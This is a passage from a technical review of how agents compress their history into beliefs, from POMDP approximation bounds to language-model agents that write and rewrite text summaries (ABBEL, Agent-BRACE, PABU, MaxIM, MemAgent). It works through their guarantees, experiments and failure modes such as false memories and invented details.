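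The main drawback is the need for a value function. Poupart and Boutilier answer that the agent's designers can compute it once in advance, while the agent has to update its belief at every step. That works for a fixed task, but if the rewards change, a correlation that was safe to drop may become important, and the agent will no longer have it.

### Planning directly with factored beliefs

McAllester and Singh (2013, originally 1999), in *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification*, had taken a different approach that doesn't require a solved POMDP. Their agent plans by considering each possible action, sampling some observations that might follow, and repeating this to a fixed depth. At every node of the resulting tree, it stores a factored belief of the kind Boyen and Koller proposed.

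A wrong belief harms this planner in two ways. It misjudges the reward at the current point, and it mispredicts the next observation, so the planner gives the wrong weight to different futures. McAllester and Singh turn Boyen and Koller's ceiling on divergence into a limit on the expected loss:

δ + 3R_max/(1 − γ)² × √(2ε/η)

Here ε is the most that one compression adds to the divergence, and δ is the loss from searching only part of the tree. The limit does not grow with time, so the agent can run indefinitely in a system that mixes. But the limit is useful only when compression is extremely accurate. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the second term is 134 R_max, while an agent whose rewards are never negative can lose at most 10 R_max. For the second term to fall below 10 R_max, ε would have to be less than 0.00006.

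They also prove a result for systems that don't mix, which include those with static targets. Errors may then accumulate, and the limit contains a term proportional to the time elapsed:

12εR_max t/(1 − γ)²

In this formula, ε measures how much one compression changes the probabilities in total. The guarantee is strongest at the start of a run and eventually becomes too weak to rule anything out.

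Poupart and Boutilier objected that such bounds are "unlikely to be useful in practice" because they convert belief error into lost reward using the worst case. In the factory example, a bound based only on the largest possible reward or penalty has to cover the case where any small shift in probability falls on the outcome that loses 2,000, so it can greatly overstate the loss. Poupart and Boutilier's own bounds use the actual plans and their values, and can prove that a particular compression is completely safe. But these bounds can also be far above the real loss, as they are in the widget problem.

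### What a compressed history has to predict

An agent can plan without a belief about the hidden state if it compresses its history into an *information state*. A compressed history is an information state if, for every action, it predicts both the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. The agent can then plan as if the information state were an ordinary, fully visible state.

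Once the machine in the factory has stamped all the parts, the agent can predict the reward of every action from three numbers: the expected rewards from processing P1 (4.4), P2 (4.4) and the last pair (2.3). These numbers don't change because the agent receives no observations. The full belief about M and the four parts would take 31 numbers.

If the agent could inspect P1, the three numbers would fail the second condition. Finding a fault in P1 would make a fault in M more likely, so the agent would need to lower the other two numbers, but it couldn't work out by how much from what it has in memory.

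An *approximate information state* meets both conditions to within a small error. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) gives a version without probabilities. It compares the costs and next memory values possible given the full history with those possible given only the compressed history. The error is at most ε if every outcome in either set is within ε of some outcome in the other. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that planning with such a memory has bounded loss. Its learning experiment is a toy problem, and it leaves open how to train these memories for realistic tasks.

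### How loose the bound for summaries is

Jeong and colleagues apply this theory, which they take from Subramanian, Sinha, Seraj and Mahajan, to running summaries. They compare the best expected total reward achievable with the full history to the best achievable with only the summary. On average, the gap is at most

√2 R_max/(1 − γ)² × √(largest information loss at any step)

The information loss is the expected KL divergence defined in the first section. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and that the target captures everything in the history that matters for rewards and future observations. If the second assumption holds only approximately, the bound gains an extra term that better summaries cannot remove.

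The square root comes from *Pinsker's inequality*, which limits the change in any event's probability to at most √(D/2) for a divergence of D nats. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) accounts for the future reward that a wrong prediction can affect, and the other sums the errors from all later steps.

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 14,142 R_max times the square root of the information loss. Total rewards lie between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so the gap can never exceed 200 R_max, and the bound is informative only if the information loss is below 0.0002 nats. The road agent's first compression lost 0.092 nats, which would give a bound of about 4,300 R_max.

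Longer runs make this harder because the upper bound on information loss grows with every rewrite. Even if each rewrite lost only a millionth of a nat, the guarantee could become meaningless after 200 rewrites.

This bound is too loose to show that a summary is good enough to act on. Jeong and colleagues use it only to justify training a summariser to preserve information about the target. But if the target includes details that no decision depends on, like the P1–P2 link in the factory example, a summariser may use its limited space to preserve them.

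### Keeping only a recent window

The simplest compression keeps the last N observations and actions and deletes everything older. To choose an action, the agent assumes it held some fixed belief N steps ago and updates that belief with the stored observations and actions. The resulting error depends on how much its actual belief at that time would still affect its current one.

Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, proved that such an agent comes close to the best possible performance if the exact filter forgets its starting belief. If it forgets at an exponential rate, the loss also shrinks exponentially as the window grows. One sufficient condition uses the factor

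α = (1 − η)(2 − q)

where η is the mixing rate under the least favourable action and q is the corresponding overlap between the readings that different states produce. Each step multiplies the expected total variation between two beliefs by at most α, so the result helps only if α is below one. On the road, both η and q are 0.4, which gives α = 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96.

This condition is easier to meet with a poor sensor. A useless sensor has q = 1, which would lower α to 0.6. This is because conditioning can increase total variation, and the formula allows for a larger increase when states produce more distinct readings. The formula leaves out the corrections that good readings provide, which are the basis of Even-Dar and colleagues' bound.

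Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel (2025), in *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces*, bound the lost performance by how much the belief still depends on its starting point after N steps. Combined with the forgetting rate above, and provided the fixed starting belief rules out no state, their result limits the expected extra cost to

4C αᴺ/(1 − γ)²

where C is the largest cost of a single step. This has the same large factor as the other bounds, but a longer window can overcome it. For a decision problem with the road's α of 0.96, a discount factor of 0.99 and costs between 0 and C, the guarantee becomes informative at a window of 147 steps. At 260 steps, it falls below 1 per cent of the largest possible loss.

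Kara and colleagues also extend the approach to continuous sensor readings by sorting them into a limited number of bins. They prove that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy of this kind from experience, without knowing the model in advance.

For a static target, η is zero and α is at least one, so this condition gives no guarantee. If a user gives an instruction once, the agent loses it after N steps unless its recent actions reveal what the instruction was.

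## Written beliefs in deduction games

The agents in the previous sections stored their beliefs as numbers, but in ABBEL a language model stores its belief as text and rewrites it after every observation. Lidayan and colleagues tested it mainly on guessing games, in which the agent has to identify something such as a secret word. The answer doesn't change during the game, so only new evidence can correct an error. In the simplest games, the exact belief is the list of answers that fit all the feedback so far, so it can be computed.

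### Playing from a written belief

Each turn uses the two calls described in the first section, one to update the belief and one to choose a guess from it. Both calls include the full rules, so compression can remove what the agent has learned but not its instructions.

In Wordle, the player has six attempts to find a five-letter word and learns after each one which letters are correct, misplaced or absent. In one game the word was GUARD. After one guess, the model's belief excluded C, O, N and Y and recorded that R was in the word but not in second place. The model then guessed STARE, added S, T and E to the excluded letters, and noted that A was third and R fourth. The updated belief was short but kept everything useful from both guesses.

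To measure how much discarding the history hurt performance, Lidayan and colleagues ran each model under three conditions. The model either acted on its written belief alone, had the full history and wrote no beliefs, or wrote beliefs and kept the full history. Each model attempted 40 tasks in each of five settings.

| Setting | Turns allowed | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wordle | 6 | 2,315 words |
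| Mastermind | 12 | 10,000 four-digit codes |
| Twenty Questions | 20 | about 1,000 topics |
| Guess My City | 20 | about 1,000 cities |
| Customer Service | 20 | about 100 faulty parts |

In the last three, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, answered the agent's questions. Customer Service is the least like a game, since the agent has to diagnose a customer's problem by suggesting checks and interpreting the replies.

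### What the models lost without the history

Models generally did worse with the belief alone than with the full history. The largest fall in success rate was 58 per cent for DeepSeek R1, 50 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and 17 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lidayan and colleagues don't say whether these are relative falls or percentage points. They are probably relative, because the paper's other percentages are relative wherever they can be checked against its tables. A fall of 50 per cent could then mean winning 30 per cent of games instead of 60.

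These figures probably overstate the typical loss, because each is the worst of five settings. They are also imprecise, since with 40 games a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 8 points. But where the gap was large, models that had both the beliefs and the history also tended to beat those with beliefs alone. This suggests that most of the loss came from the missing history, not from the extra step of writing a belief.

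All three models are now old. DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024, R1 in January 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Gemini, the newest, lost the least. Current models may lose even less, but three models are weak evidence of a trend.

By the twentieth turn, V3's beliefs averaged 21 per cent of the length of the full history, R1's 27 per cent and Gemini's 52 per cent. In Twenty Questions and Guess My City, Gemini's beliefs were longer than the history because the model copied out every answer and added its own analysis.

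Copying has an advantage, however, because the agent can return to earlier answers. In one Twenty Questions task, the answer was a waistcoat. After 15 questions, R1's belief was a single paragraph about a strapless piece of bridal wear. Gemini's belief was also wrong, describing a short-sleeved shirt worn with a tuxedo, but it included a numbered list of the answers so far. One of them was that the garment had "pleats or embroidery", so when its guesses about pleats failed, Gemini could go back and consider embroidery. R1's paragraph no longer showed which answer had led to which conclusion. Merging Gaussian components causes the same problem, since the agent can't later remove the influence of one bad reading.

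When R1 had both a belief and the history, it often ignored the belief and worked everything out again from the history. This took extra reasoning. R1 used 62 per cent fewer tokens (word fragments) to choose an action when it had only the belief than when it had only the history. But rereading the history also gives a model a chance to catch a mistake before acting on it.

### A false memory in Mastermind

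Errors in the beliefs were most common in Wordle and Mastermind, where each update takes careful reasoning. Lidayan and colleagues give a Mastermind example of the false memories mentioned in the first section. Feedback in Mastermind gives the number of digits in the right place and the number of others that are in the code but in the wrong place.

The secret code was 4518. After four guesses, R1's belief excluded 0, 6 and 9 and listed 12 possible codes, including the correct one. All 12 began with 45, followed by one digit from 1, 2 and 3 and one from 7 and 8, in either order.

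R1 then guessed 4517 and was told that three digits were in the right place and the fourth was not in the code. Of the 12 codes, only 4518, 4527 and 4537 fit this feedback. But R1 also used feedback from an earlier guess it had never made to conclude that the last digit must be 7. Its new belief excluded the digits 1 and 8 and listed only 4527 and 4537.

The old belief still contained the true code, so compression did not directly remove it. The model made the error while updating. But the old belief did not include the earlier guesses, so the model could not check its false memory against them.

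The paper covers only this one update, but the rules of the game determine what feedback R1 would get on its next guess. If R1 guessed 4527, it would learn that two digits are in the right place and the other two are not in the code. This is impossible under either of the codes R1 still considers. An exact Bayesian update could not recover from this contradiction, but a language model can detect it and abandon part of its belief.

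But R1 could not determine which part to abandon. With the full history, it could now identify the code as 4518, the only one of the three remaining codes that fits the latest feedback. If it uses only the opening 45 and the latest feedback, 64 codes are possible, and if it uses only the latest feedback, 384 are. It would have six guesses left to gather the lost evidence again. In Wordle, an error made on the third guess and discovered on the fourth would leave only two guesses.

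### Grading beliefs during training

Lidayan and colleagues next used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward, to train a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rewarding only wins gives the model little indication of which belief went wrong. *Belief grading* adds a reward for the beliefs. For each update, the model writes a second belief from the same input, a grader scores both versions, and training favours the better one. The grades are separate from the game reward because the model could otherwise earn more by playing longer.

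One test was Combination Lock, a version of Wordle with a code of three different characters. The grader can compare the model's belief with the truth in this game. Another language model converts the belief into a list of possible characters for each position, and the belief is rewarded only if all three lists are exactly right. Grading stops at the first wrong belief in each game, so the model is not penalised again for later errors that follow from it.

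This training closed the gap with an agent that had the full history and also shortened the beliefs. The model had trained on 720 possible codes made of digits, but the result held on a harder test with 3,360 possible codes made of letters.

Like a factored belief, the grader cannot represent constraints that link positions. For example, if 0 is in the code but not in first place, it must be second or third. Separate lists for each position can show that 0 is possible in both places, but not that it must be in one of them.

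In the other test, the agent wrote a short computer program for a simulated user whose first request left out important details. No exact belief exists for this task, so the grader measures how well the model can reconstruct the user's latest reply from the new belief. The score is

ln P(latest reply | old belief, last question, new belief)

If the user asks for results rounded to two decimal places and the new belief includes this, the reply becomes easier to predict and the score rises. Jeong and colleagues also reward summaries for being informative. But this score covers only the latest reply, and the model also has the old belief when it reconstructs that reply. A new belief that kept the latest reply and dropped everything earlier could still score well, and only the reward for the finished program would discourage that.

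Lidayan and colleagues report that grading reduced the gap with the full-history agent from 21 to 8 per cent, but in their results table it fell from 12 to 8 per cent for tests passed and from 20 to 9 per cent for tasks fully solved. Grading also halved the training needed. In an earlier version of the experiment, the agent trained without grading caught up after 100 training steps, so the benefit may be mostly faster learning.

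Lidayan and colleagues also tried a penalty on the longest belief in each run, on a task where the agent searches for answers to several questions at once. On tests with 16 questions, the full-history agent answered 3.63 correctly on average and needed room for about 9,600 tokens. The belief-only agent answered 3.44 with about 1,040 tokens, and the penalty reduced this to about 730 without lowering the score. With only two questions, though, the penalty lowered the average from 0.73 to 0.67. The penalty applies only to beliefs of more than 400 tokens, because they found that compressing beliefs too far did serious harm.

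A short belief can also contain errors that are easy to miss. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether the building at 200 West Street is taller than the one at 888 7th Avenue, but the belief contains an answer for a building at 110 West 7th Street.

### Attaching a degree of certainty to each claim

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan et al., 2026) argues that written summaries, including ABBEL's, reduce a belief to a single best guess and discard the uncertainty. This would lose even more than replacing several peaks with one broad Gaussian, which keeps the variance. The criticism does not fit every ABBEL belief, since R1's Mastermind belief listed 12 codes. But a list does not show which possibilities are more likely, and an agent exploring a building can't list every possible layout.

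Agent-BRACE uses one model to maintain the belief and another to choose actions. The belief is a set of short claims, each with one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The second model receives the goal, these claims and the latest observation. Training rewards the belief model for consistent updates, correct claims, use of the full range of labels and success in the task. Another language model judges consistency and correctness.

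Singh and colleagues trained the system on one kind of text adventure, in which the agent explores rooms and handles objects, and tested it on that kind and two others. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, and compared several versions.

| Version | Success with Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Success with Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Only two labels, confirmed and unknown | 68.3 | 65.3 |
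| Seven labels, belief model frozen | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| Plain summary, belief model frozen | 39.4 | 45.3 |
| Full history, trained by reinforcement learning | 58.3 | 74.0 |

The full method beat plain summaries by more than 30 points, but much of that gain came from training, which the model that wrote the plain summaries did not have. Labelled claims beat plain summaries by 11 or 12 points when both versions used frozen models, which is a fairer comparison. Reducing the seven labels to two lowered scores by 4.5 points with one model and 14 with the other, which also suggests that degrees of certainty help.

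The labels were not very accurate. Singh and colleagues converted them to probabilities and calculated the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Over the first 14 steps, the score improved from 0.40 to 0.28, while the share of claims marked "confirmed" rose from 21 to 52 per cent. An agent that always answered 50 per cent would do better, scoring 0.25, although they describe the final score as better than chance. The conversion may partly explain the poor score, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of zero.

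Still, the score improved as the belief model kept rewriting. Over these few steps, new evidence corrected more error than the rewriting added. Training runs lasted at most 15 turns and tests up to 100, so the scores cover only the early part of a long game.

Labelling claims separately can also lose the connections between them, as in the earlier example of the two bridges. The model can easily fix this in text by writing "exactly one of the two bridges is closed" as a separate claim, but it first has to identify the connection as important.

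### Rewarding clear summaries

Liu and colleagues measure *belief entropy*, the uncertainty in a model's answer to a question about its progress (see the first section). In successful runs, it fell as the agent gathered evidence, while in failed runs it usually stayed level or rose. Choosing the lowest-entropy run out of five improved accuracy without any training.

Liu and colleagues then used the measure as a training reward. After each summary, the model earns

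α / (1 + eᴴ) + reward for the final answer

where H is the belief entropy and α sets its importance. With α = 1, the first term is 0.5 when the model is completely certain, and falls to 0.27 when H is 1.

They tested this on questions whose answers were scattered through very long texts, which the agent read in pieces while rewriting a summary. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with the entropy reward scored 82.2 per cent on texts of 7,000 tokens and 79.8 per cent on texts of 1.75 million. It kept 97 per cent of its accuracy, while the same kind of agent trained without the reward kept 98 per cent. The clearest benefit came at 3.5 million tokens, where the reward raised accuracy from 71.1 to 76.5 per cent.

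Even without that reward, accuracy fell by less than 10 points while the text became 500 times longer. We would expect a much faster drop if every rewrite lost a fixed share of the important facts. But the agent knew the question from the start, so it could tell what to keep.

R1's Mastermind error shows the risk of rewarding certainty. The correct belief contained three equally likely codes, with an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The false belief contained only two, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, so a reward for low entropy alone would favour it. The reward for the final answer counteracts this, but it arrives only at the end, a weakness that belief entropy was meant to fix. Singh and colleagues' reward for using the full range of labels also counteracts this, by discouraging the model from marking everything as confirmed.

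### Keeping selected observations unchanged

An agent can also avoid rewriting errors by rewriting less. In *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps the user's request, a short note on its progress, the actions it has tried at the current stage, the actions now available and a selection of past observations. The model keeps or drops each new observation. Kept observations stay in their original form, so repeated paraphrasing can't distort them, but dropped observations are lost even if they matter later.

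On eight sets of tasks, PABU succeeded 81.0 per cent of the time, compared with 65.4 per cent for the best earlier system trained on the same examples. The earlier system used the full history. Most of this gain may have come from better training rather than the form of the belief. When Jiang and colleagues kept the full history and changed only which actions the model learned to imitate, success in a separate test on household tasks rose from 48.5 to 84.5 per cent. Switching to PABU's compact belief then raised it to 90.0 per cent and halved the text the model had to read.

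What the agent should keep depends on the task. In Wordle, it needs its earlier guesses and the feedback on them. In the household tasks, it could do without old observations but needed a record of the actions it had tried. A progress note works badly when progress is not a simple sequence of stages. In Singh and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-4B, PABU succeeded in 82.2 per cent of games of the kind it had trained on but only 32.5 per cent of cooking games, which had a different structure.

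### Whether agents act on the beliefs they state

A correct belief helps only if the agent uses it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It saw the whole grid at every step, so it had no history to compress.

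The model still made mistakes that its stated beliefs should have prevented. In three cases the researchers examined, it walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. They also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to see which move it preferred and what it believed about the grid. Only 14 of the 682 changes in its preferred move coincided with any of its six answers about the grid changing from right to wrong or the reverse. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers remained correct.

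This doesn't show that ABBEL agents ignore their beliefs. Okcu and colleagues asked about the grid in separate queries, which may have drawn out information the model did not use when choosing its move. In ABBEL, the written belief is in the model's context when it acts.

Another of their experiments suggests that such text can strongly affect the model's choice of move. They added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. When the model gave the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7 at that point, it always switched to the suggested move. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched 62.5 per cent of the time, whereas a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases overall. A written belief usually describes the situation rather than recommending a move, so it may have less influence. But if a false conclusion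 such as "the last digit must be 7" has a similar effect, an agent that sees only its summary will probably act on that conclusion until feedback contradicts it.

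## A running summary of a paper or a conversation

An agent reading a scientific paper or following a long conversation often has to choose what to keep before anyone asks it a question. This is harder than in a deduction game, where the agent can tell from the rules which details matter. MaxIM, the training method from Jeong and colleagues, addresses the harder case by training a language model to keep a running summary of limited length. A second model, which the training leaves unchanged, then uses the summary to answer questions or reply to a user.

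### How losses pass from one summary to the next

Different histories can lead to the same summary. As Liu and colleagues point out, someone who has only the summary must in effect average over the beliefs that all those histories would support. Suppose a paper is equally likely to report that a drug works or that it doesn't, and the summary reads only "the paper tests a drug". Someone who has read the full text knows the result, but someone who has read only the summary can give each result a probability of just 50 per cent. The summary has lost ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information.

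Write Y for the target, Hₜ for everything read up to step t, zₜ for the summary, and Lₜ for the input to the latest rewrite, which is the old summary plus the newest piece. Then

I(Y; Hₜ | zₜ) = I(Y; Lₜ | zₜ) + I(Y; Hₜ₋₁ | Lₜ)

This is the sum from the first section. The total loss, on the left, equals what this rewrite dropped plus what the older text could still have added. The proof uses the same decomposition as the proof of the data-processing inequality. The older text and the rewrite's input together contain the whole history, so their information about Y can be split into these two parts. The new summary drops out of the last term because the model wrote it from Lₜ alone.

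If each new observation depends on the past only through the target, the last term is at most the total loss at the previous step. Each rewrite therefore adds at most its own local loss, ε, so the total loss after t rewrites is at most tε.

That condition is easy to break. Suppose the question is whether two coin tosses match, and the text reports one toss in each of two chunks. Neither toss alone helps answer the question, so dropping each one gives a local loss of zero, and the upper bound is also zero. But the summary's reader has only a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and the actual loss is 0.69 nats. The equation still holds, because the loss appears in its last term. The bound fails because the second toss depends on the first once the answer is fixed. Papers have many such pairs, for example a symbol defined in one section and used in another.

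Even when the condition holds, the bound doesn't imply that losses grow in proportion to the number of rewrites. They would if every rewrite lost ε by dropping a different fact, but only until nothing was left to lose. The answers to five questions with four options each carry at most 5 ln 4 = 6.9 nats, and with ε = 0.5 the bound exceeds that after 14 rewrites. If the summary has room for the exact belief, the loss can stay at zero, because the model can update that belief exactly at each step. The proof also doesn't account for old errors fading, which would lower the ceiling to ε/γ for a target that mixes.

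### What a token budget rules out

A summary of at most K tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of V tokens, can carry no more than K ln V + ln 2 nats. The loss is therefore at least

I(Y; H) − K ln V − ln 2

whenever this is positive. Suppose the target is a random six-digit code, worth 13.8 nats, and the memory holds up to three digits. Its capacity is at most 7.6 nats, so at least 6.2 nats are lost however cleverly the agent writes.

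Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, turn a shortage of memory into a minimum error rate. They use Fano's inequality, which relates uncertainty about an answer to the chance of getting it wrong. Measured in bits, the error rate is at least

(uncertainty of the answer − memory size − 1) / log₂(number of possible answers)

The six-digit code needs 19.9 bits, and the three-digit memory has 1,111 possible contents, or 10.1 bits. The formula gives a valid but loose lower bound of 44 per cent on the error rate. The true minimum is 99.9 per cent, because 1,111 possible contents can lead to the right answer for at most 1,111 of the million codes.

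For a realistic summary, neither limit matters if the agent knows the questions. With a vocabulary of only 10,000 tokens, a 500-token summary could carry about 4,600 nats, far more than the 6.9 needed for five multiple-choice answers. An agent that doesn't know the questions has to prepare for all of them. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that this takes extra memory roughly equal to the entropy of the question, but it can take much more. Suppose a text contains 1,024 independent yes-or-no facts and someone will ask about one of them at random, so the question has an entropy of 10 bits. The agent needs one bit of memory if it knows the question, but 1,024 bits to be sure of answering correctly if it doesn't.

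### Why rewarding prediction invites invention

A final score alone gives a summariser too little guidance. An earlier method, *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite a short memory as it read. The reward depended only on the final answer, so if the answer was right, every rewrite in that run earned the same credit, including any that had dropped something useful.

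MaxIM adds a reward after each rewrite. A separate language model, the *critic*, calculates how much the new summary helps it predict the target:

ln q(answers | summary) − ln q(answers | no summary)

Here q is the critic's probability, and the score is an average per token. The subtraction stops easy questions from giving a poor summary a high score. In a test before the main training, the subtraction raised the correlation between the score and the accuracy of the final answers from 0.05 to 0.32.

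This reward alone does not penalise made-up details. Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure, and the model's summary adds an invented figure of 412 patients for the trial. If no question is about the number of patients, the score stays the same. The answers to a few questions take up little of the available space, and a language model will readily fill the rest with plausible text.

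The second reward, for *consistency*, therefore scores the summary itself:

ln q(summary | old summary and new text) − ln q(summary | neither)

If the new text makes a phrase a hundred times more probable, that phrase scores ln 100 ≈ 4.6. An invented phrase is no more probable with the text than without it, so it scores zero or less. Because the summary's score is an average over its tokens, padding lowers it. For example, ten tokens that score 2 each average 2, and adding ten invented tokens that score 0 reduces the average to 1. Jeong and colleagues considered the reverse test, which measures how well the critic can reconstruct the text from the summary. They rejected it because adding a false sentence to a true summary need not make the text harder to reconstruct.

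But the critic checks each summary against the previous summary, not the original text. Once a false claim is in the summary, copying it forward counts as consistent, so the reward discourages new false claims but does little to remove old ones.

### Reading a paper in 500-token pieces

The reading test used 338 recent papers that the summarising model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had not seen in training. The model read each paper in up to 25 chunks of about 500 tokens and kept a summary of at most 500 tokens. After the last chunk, another copy of the model answered five multiple-choice questions from the final summary alone. The summarising copy did not see the questions.

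Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option for "not enough information". A correct answer scored 1 point, the fifth option scored 0 and a wrong answer lost a third of a point, so random guessing scored 0 on average. The fifth option was essential because without it every method scored between 88 and 94 per cent, as the answering model could rule out implausible options once it had the paper's topic.

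A separate test used questions about details from chunks 3 to 7, which had to survive another 13 to 22 rewrites.

| Training | Score on whole paper (%) | Score on early details (%) | Claims that the paper contradicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompting only | 31.3 | 17.4 | 0.5 |
| Imitation of good summaries | 38.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| Task reward only | 54.4 | 32.2 | 0.7 |
| MaxIM | 66.4 | 48.6 | 1.1 |

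The contradiction figures come from the whole-paper test. GPT-4.1, a model from a different company, checked each claim in the final summary against the paper.

Missing information caused nearly all the lost marks. With MaxIM's summaries, the answering model chose "not enough information" for 32 per cent of the questions. Together with the score, this implies it got about 67 per cent right and 1 per cent wrong.

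MaxIM scored 34.3 per cent with a 100-token summary, more than prompting the untrained model achieved with 500 tokens, so the token budget was not what limited the untrained model. Prompting needed 2,000 tokens to reach 64.3 per cent. The untrained model also changed its summary less once the summary was full. It included about half of the claims from the first five chunks when it read them, but only 15 per cent of those from the last five. For MaxIM, the share fell from 50 to 27 per cent.

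The model trained by imitation shows the clearest sign of errors building up. It learned from summaries written by a stronger model that could see the questions, but in use it had to continue from its own summaries, including their mistakes. GPT-4.1 judged its summary more useful than the untrained model's in 77 per cent of comparisons after three chunks, 26 per cent after ten and 13 per cent after twenty.

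Jeong and colleagues also tried generating eight versions of each rewrite, keeping the one with the highest immediate reward and training a model on the results. The model scored 29.1 per cent, slightly below prompting. A summary full of details from the current chunk can get a high immediate reward but leave no room for details from later chunks. MaxIM avoids this by also giving each rewrite credit for the rewards that follow it.

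MaxIM's lead depends heavily on when the extra rewards stop. They apply in full for the first 450 of 1,000 training steps, then fade to zero by step 600, leaving only the task reward. When Jeong and colleagues kept them on throughout, the score was 57.1 per cent, less than 3 points above training with the task reward alone. Fading them out earlier or later gave about 61 per cent. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which covers differences between papers but not between training runs, so it is hard to tell how reliably the best schedule would score highest if training were repeated.

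The consistency reward also seems to have helped for a different reason than the theory suggests. Removing it lowered the reading score from 66.4 to 51.5 per cent, but also lowered the share of contradicted claims from 1.1 to 0.6 per cent. Invented claims were already rare in this task. The reward may have helped by favouring specific statements over general ones, since a vague sentence is nearly as probable without the text as with it.

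### Conversations where a summary made things worse

In the second task, a language model played a user with a changing hidden state of ten fields, including goals, mood, patience and specific requirements. The summariser kept an estimate of this state in up to 1,024 tokens. An assistant then replied to the user, seeing only this estimate, the latest message and the exchange just before it. Jeong and colleagues based the simulated users on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

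GPT-4.1 read each of 500 test conversations and rated the user's satisfaction from 1 to 10. An assistant with no summary averaged 8.58 overall and 8.08 on the 158 conversations that had lasted at least ten turns without a summary. The table shows how each summariser changed these averages.

| Training of the summariser | Change, all conversations | Change, long conversations | Contradicted claims (%) |
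|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompting only | −0.09 | −0.09 | 11.0 |
| Imitation | −0.04 | −0.21 | 9.0 |
| MemAgent's method | −0.28 | −0.15 | 9.4 |
| Task reward only | −0.30 | −0.37 | 7.0 |
| MaxIM | +0.05 | +0.11 | 4.3 |

Four of the five summarisers lowered the average, but the falls for prompting and imitation are within the margin of error, as is MaxIM's gain. MaxIM's 0.35-point advantage over the task reward alone is much clearer. So the experiment shows that MaxIM avoided harm, but not that its summaries made users more satisfied than having no summaries. MaxIM did best at remembering the user's preferences in long conversations, where it gained 0.30 points.

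Jeong and colleagues attribute the assistant's worse performance to wrong beliefs, which led it to act on false assumptions. The task reward scored only the final estimate, so mistakes along the way could go unpenalised. This can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained summariser produced the most contradicted claims but did little harm. GPT-4.1 also judged the task-reward summaries more truthful than the untrained ones at every turn it checked, yet the assistant did worse with them. A detailed, confident estimate may influence the assistant more than a vague one, so that its remaining errors do more damage, but the experiment did not test this.

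The consistency reward worked as intended here. Without it, 6.5 per cent of claims contradicted the conversation, compared with 4.3 per cent for the full method. Users rarely state their mood and intentions outright, so the summariser can invent them more easily than the contents of a paper.

Accuracy also fell in the longest conversations. On a 10-point scale, MaxIM's estimates averaged 9.0 at the end of the test conversations but 8.5 at turn 15, beyond the 12 turns used in training. With the task reward alone, they fell from 8.8 to 7.8. Some of the fall may be because users who are still unsatisfied after 15 turns are probably harder to understand.

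### What the two tests leave open

The trained summarisers, the critic, the assistant and the simulated user all used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Newer or different models might lose less information or make other mistakes. GPT-4.1 rated satisfaction and checked for contradictions, so those results depend on its judgement. A second judge, from the Gemini family, gave similar results for how well the reading summaries matched their papers, but no people took part in the conversations or rated them.

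The reading test also can't separate the effect of rewriting from that of length, because every chunk had about 500 tokens, so a longer text always meant more rewrites. A direct test would split the same 12,500 tokens into 5, 25 or 50 chunks and compare the results, with each version trained for its own chunk size.

The final scores also don't show when a fact disappeared. A model could score 48.6 per cent on early details by writing down every relevant fact and then losing about 4 per cent of the remaining facts at each of 17 or so rewrites. The score would fit equally well if the model never wrote down half the facts and kept the rest perfectly. Better copying would fix the first problem, but the second requires better judgement about what to record.

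### MemAgent and 700 rewrites

MemAgent, developed by Yu and colleagues, has an easier task in one important respect, because it is given the question while it reads. It reads chunks of 5,000 tokens and, after each one, rewrites a memory of at most 1,024 tokens. After training on texts of up to 60,000 tokens, the 14-billion-parameter version answered 80.5 per cent of questions correctly on texts of 7,000 tokens and 71.1 per cent on texts of 3.5 million tokens, which required about 700 rewrites.

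As with the similar agents in the previous section, the model has the question, so it can select the relevant facts. Each later rewrite then only has to copy those facts, so the local loss can be close to zero and the total loss over 700 rewrites can still be small.

Yu and colleagues also varied a fact's age while holding the text's length fixed, by putting the relevant facts in the first fifth of the text, the last fifth or elsewhere. In a text of 448,000 tokens, a fact at the start has to be kept through about 90 rewrites, while one in the last fifth has to be kept through at most 18. Averaged over all lengths, accuracy was about one point higher when the facts came early. With 128 questions per setting, this difference is too small to mean much, but the result rules out a large drop in accuracy with age.

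They also came close to running the missing test of update count. In one comparison, they reduced the chunk size from 5,000 to 1,928 tokens, so the same text needed about two and a half times as many rewrites. Accuracy at finding a single hidden item in 512,000 tokens hardly changed, at 97.9 per cent compared with 98.2. But they also enlarged the memory from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, which could have offset any harm from the extra rewrites.

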